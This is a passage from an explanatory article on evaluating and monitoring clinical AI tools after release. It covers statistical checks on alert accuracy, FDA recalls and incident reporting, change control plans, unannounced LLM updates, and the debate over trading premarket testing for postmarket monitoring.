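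Outcomes are the best evidence, but they often arrive late or not at all. The MASAI researchers had to wait two years to count interval cancers. A patient whom the software wrongly clears may fall ill at another hospital, and doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem low-risk, so missed cases tend to stay hidden. Clinicians can look for them by reviewing the records of a random sample of patients without alerts, but the sample must be large. If 1% of those patients have sepsis, reviewing 300 records will turn up about three cases.

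### When treatment makes a correct prediction look wrong

A useful alert can also distort the figures used to judge it. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 30 of whom will need intensive care unless staff intervene. The staff treat all 100 and prevent half of those 30 admissions, so only 15 of the flagged patients go to intensive care. The measured PPV is then 15%, down from 30% in the silent trial, when nobody saw the alerts. The model is as good as before, and the PPV fell because treatment prevented 15 admissions. If the developer retrained the model on these records, it would learn that such patients are at low risk. The pneumonia models came to treat asthma as protective in the same way.

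The distortion is largest for predictions of events that treatment can prevent. It is small for conditions that a test can quickly confirm, such as a blood clot visible on a scan an hour later. It can also make a model look more accurate than it is, as when a sepsis alert prompts orders that count towards the definition of sepsis.

One partial remedy is to record what treatment each patient received after the alert and have clinicians judge whether the patient was already getting worse when it appeared. It is better to hide a small random share of the alerts and compare those patients with the ones whose alerts were shown. This measures both how accurate the alerts are when they don't influence treatment and how much showing them helps patients. Hiding alerts is acceptable only while their benefit is unproven and the patients whose alerts are hidden still get the usual care.

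### Telling a real decline from a bad week

Suppose a hospital's alert has a PPV of 30% at baseline and goes off 50 times a week, so that about 15 alerts are correct. One week only 10 are correct, a PPV of 20%. If the true PPV p has not changed, the figure for n alerts will lie within this range about 95% of the time:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Period | Alerts | Range expected by chance | Observed PPV |
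|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 50 | 17% to 43% | 20% |
| Four weeks | 200 | 24% to 36% | 20% |

The single week is within the range. Weeks at least that bad would occur about four times a year with nothing wrong, and a team that investigated each one would soon stop taking the investigations seriously. The hospital should investigate four weeks at 20%, however, because chance alone would produce a result that low only about once in 1,000 such periods.

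The calculation assumes that the 30% baseline is exact. If that figure came from only 200 alerts, a fall of ten points is barely outside the range expected by chance. Small groups also take much longer to assess. If one alert in ten concerns a patient under 40, the hospital needs 40 weeks to collect 200 alerts for that group.

A real fall in PPV can occur without the model getting worse. If the share of patients with sepsis fell from 5% to 3%, PPV would drop from 30% to 20% even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Faster treatment could also lower PPV. The team should therefore check the inputs first, then the number of cases, then what staff do after an alert, and only then consider retraining.

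Waiting four weeks is reasonable for an alert that sends a nurse to look at a patient, but it would be reckless for a program that has just recommended more than twice the right dose because it read pounds as kilograms. That error will recur with the next patient whose weight is in pounds, so the hospital should switch the program off after one confirmed case. A hospital should also stop using software at once if it mixes up patients or if a data feed it depends on breaks.

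A sudden rise in alerts can also justify switching a tool off. Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that the share of patients who triggered the original Epic sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21% across 24 American hospitals early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The University of Michigan switched its alert off in April 2020. Many of the flagged patients were no doubt very ill, but their nurses already knew that. Before launch, hospitals should write down the limits at which they will investigate a tool or stop using it, who may switch it off at night, and how staff will work without it.

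### Recalls, incident reports and local monitoring

Developers find faults after release, often quickly. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These figures do not measure harm, because a recall can be as minor as a software fix. They also exclude unnoticed faults, and slow drift is easy to overlook.

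Incident reports are an even weaker guide. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found fewer than 1,000 reports for more than 800 AI devices in the FDA's public database of adverse events for 2010 to 2023, and a few products accounted for most of them. The low count doesn't show that the devices are safe, because the reporting system was designed for events such as a broken part or an injury. A model that misses 5% more cancers than it did last year produces no single event to report.

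The reports that do exist rarely establish a cause. The maker of TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, added AI to it in 2021. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events involving the system since then, compared with seven before. The system's current owner says no credible evidence links the AI to the alleged injuries. Readers can't tell whether the rate rose without knowing how many operations used the system in each period.

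Much of the detection therefore falls to hospitals. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. The results are more encouraging in a 2025 federal data brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, where 79% of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 reported some evaluation or monitoring after launch. But these answers are self-reported, and a hospital that checked one model once could give the same answer as one that checks every model weekly.

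Nobody has settled who should monitor AI tools after deployment. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening." According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association also sees gaps in how devices are monitored after release. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices encourages such monitoring but doesn't require it, as a commenter quoted by RAPS pointed out.

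### When the software itself changes

An update can improve a model on average and still make it worse for some patients, so each new version needs testing. But if every update also needed a new application to the FDA, developers would put off useful improvements. The FDA therefore lets developers submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) when they apply for authorisation. The plan describes the intended changes, how the developer will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application.

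For example, a plan for a sepsis score might allow retraining once a year on recent patients. The developer could release the new version only if its AUROC on held-out patients was at least 0.80 and its sensitivity had not fallen in any age group. Extending the score to children would fall outside the plan and require a new application. Covington notes that the FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorized them. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a draft bill that would go further and let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis.

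A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) works well when the developer decides what changes and when. It works poorly for a product built on another company's LLM, because the supplier may alter the model without the developer's knowledge. The answers may then change even though the notes, prompts and screens stay the same. In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how developers should detect and respond to such changes. Covington gives contracts and technical controls as examples of what the FDA has in mind.

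Innolitics advises developers to negotiate advance notice of changes and the right to stay on a fixed version. A fixed version delays changes, but suppliers eventually retire old models, and the developer then has to test the replacement. Innolitics has also proposed rerunning a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes. If the test has 300 cases and an update raises the rate of severe errors from 0.1% to 1%, the first run after the update has about a 95% chance of showing at least one severe error. The old model would also show at least one in about a quarter of runs, so a single error should lead to more testing before anyone concludes that the model has changed. Comparing new answers with old ones, case by case, may reveal an update sooner than counting errors.

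The FDA has also suggested a voluntary master file, in which an LLM supplier would give the agency confidential information about a model, including commitments to announce updates. Device developers could then refer to the file in their own applications. In MedTech Dive's report, one lawyer compared it to the file a gel capsule maker might submit so that the FDA can assess a drug without the drug company learning how the capsule is made. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have little incentive to disclose much.

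### Could monitoring replace some testing before release?

The discussion paper also asks whether the FDA should accept greater uncertainty about a generative AI device before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three possible parts of that monitoring: repeating the benchmark tests against the original pass marks, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift.

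Innolitics, which sells this kind of work, strongly favours trading studies before release for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, and that a small company may go bankrupt paying for it, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Monitoring can also cover enough users to measure rare errors. A product with 2,000 users a day would reach in a month the 60,000 needed to show that the chest pain adviser misses fewer than 0.1% of emergencies. Delaying release has drawbacks too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients.

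But those 60,000 users would be patients. If one in 20 has an emergency and the adviser misses 1% of emergencies, one person a day who needs a hospital will get advice to stay at home. If the developer takes three months to collect outcomes, about 90 people will get that advice before the first reliable result. The developer may never learn what happened to them unless it has arranged to follow up its users.

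There are also doubts about whether the FDA would, or could, hold developers to their side of the bargain. Lenz says the FDA has suggested similar bargains for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them. The agency's current quality rules require new testing after release when a product's design changes, but an LLM product can drift without a design change. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways.

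There is little experience to settle the argument. The US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none that uses generative AI. Innolitics, however, counts UpDoc, the LLM product with a fixed protocol, as a cleared LLM device. The FDA is already trying the trade on a small scale in its TEMPO pilot, which exempts companies from authorisation before release while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

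The trade makes most sense where errors do limited harm and are discovered quickly, as with instructions for a blood test, and least sense for the chest pain adviser, whose worst errors are fatal and may never be reported to the developer. Even for the safer uses, the FDA would need to set a deadline for the developer's results and withdraw the product if the developer missed it, because companies would otherwise have a strong incentive to release early and monitor slowly.
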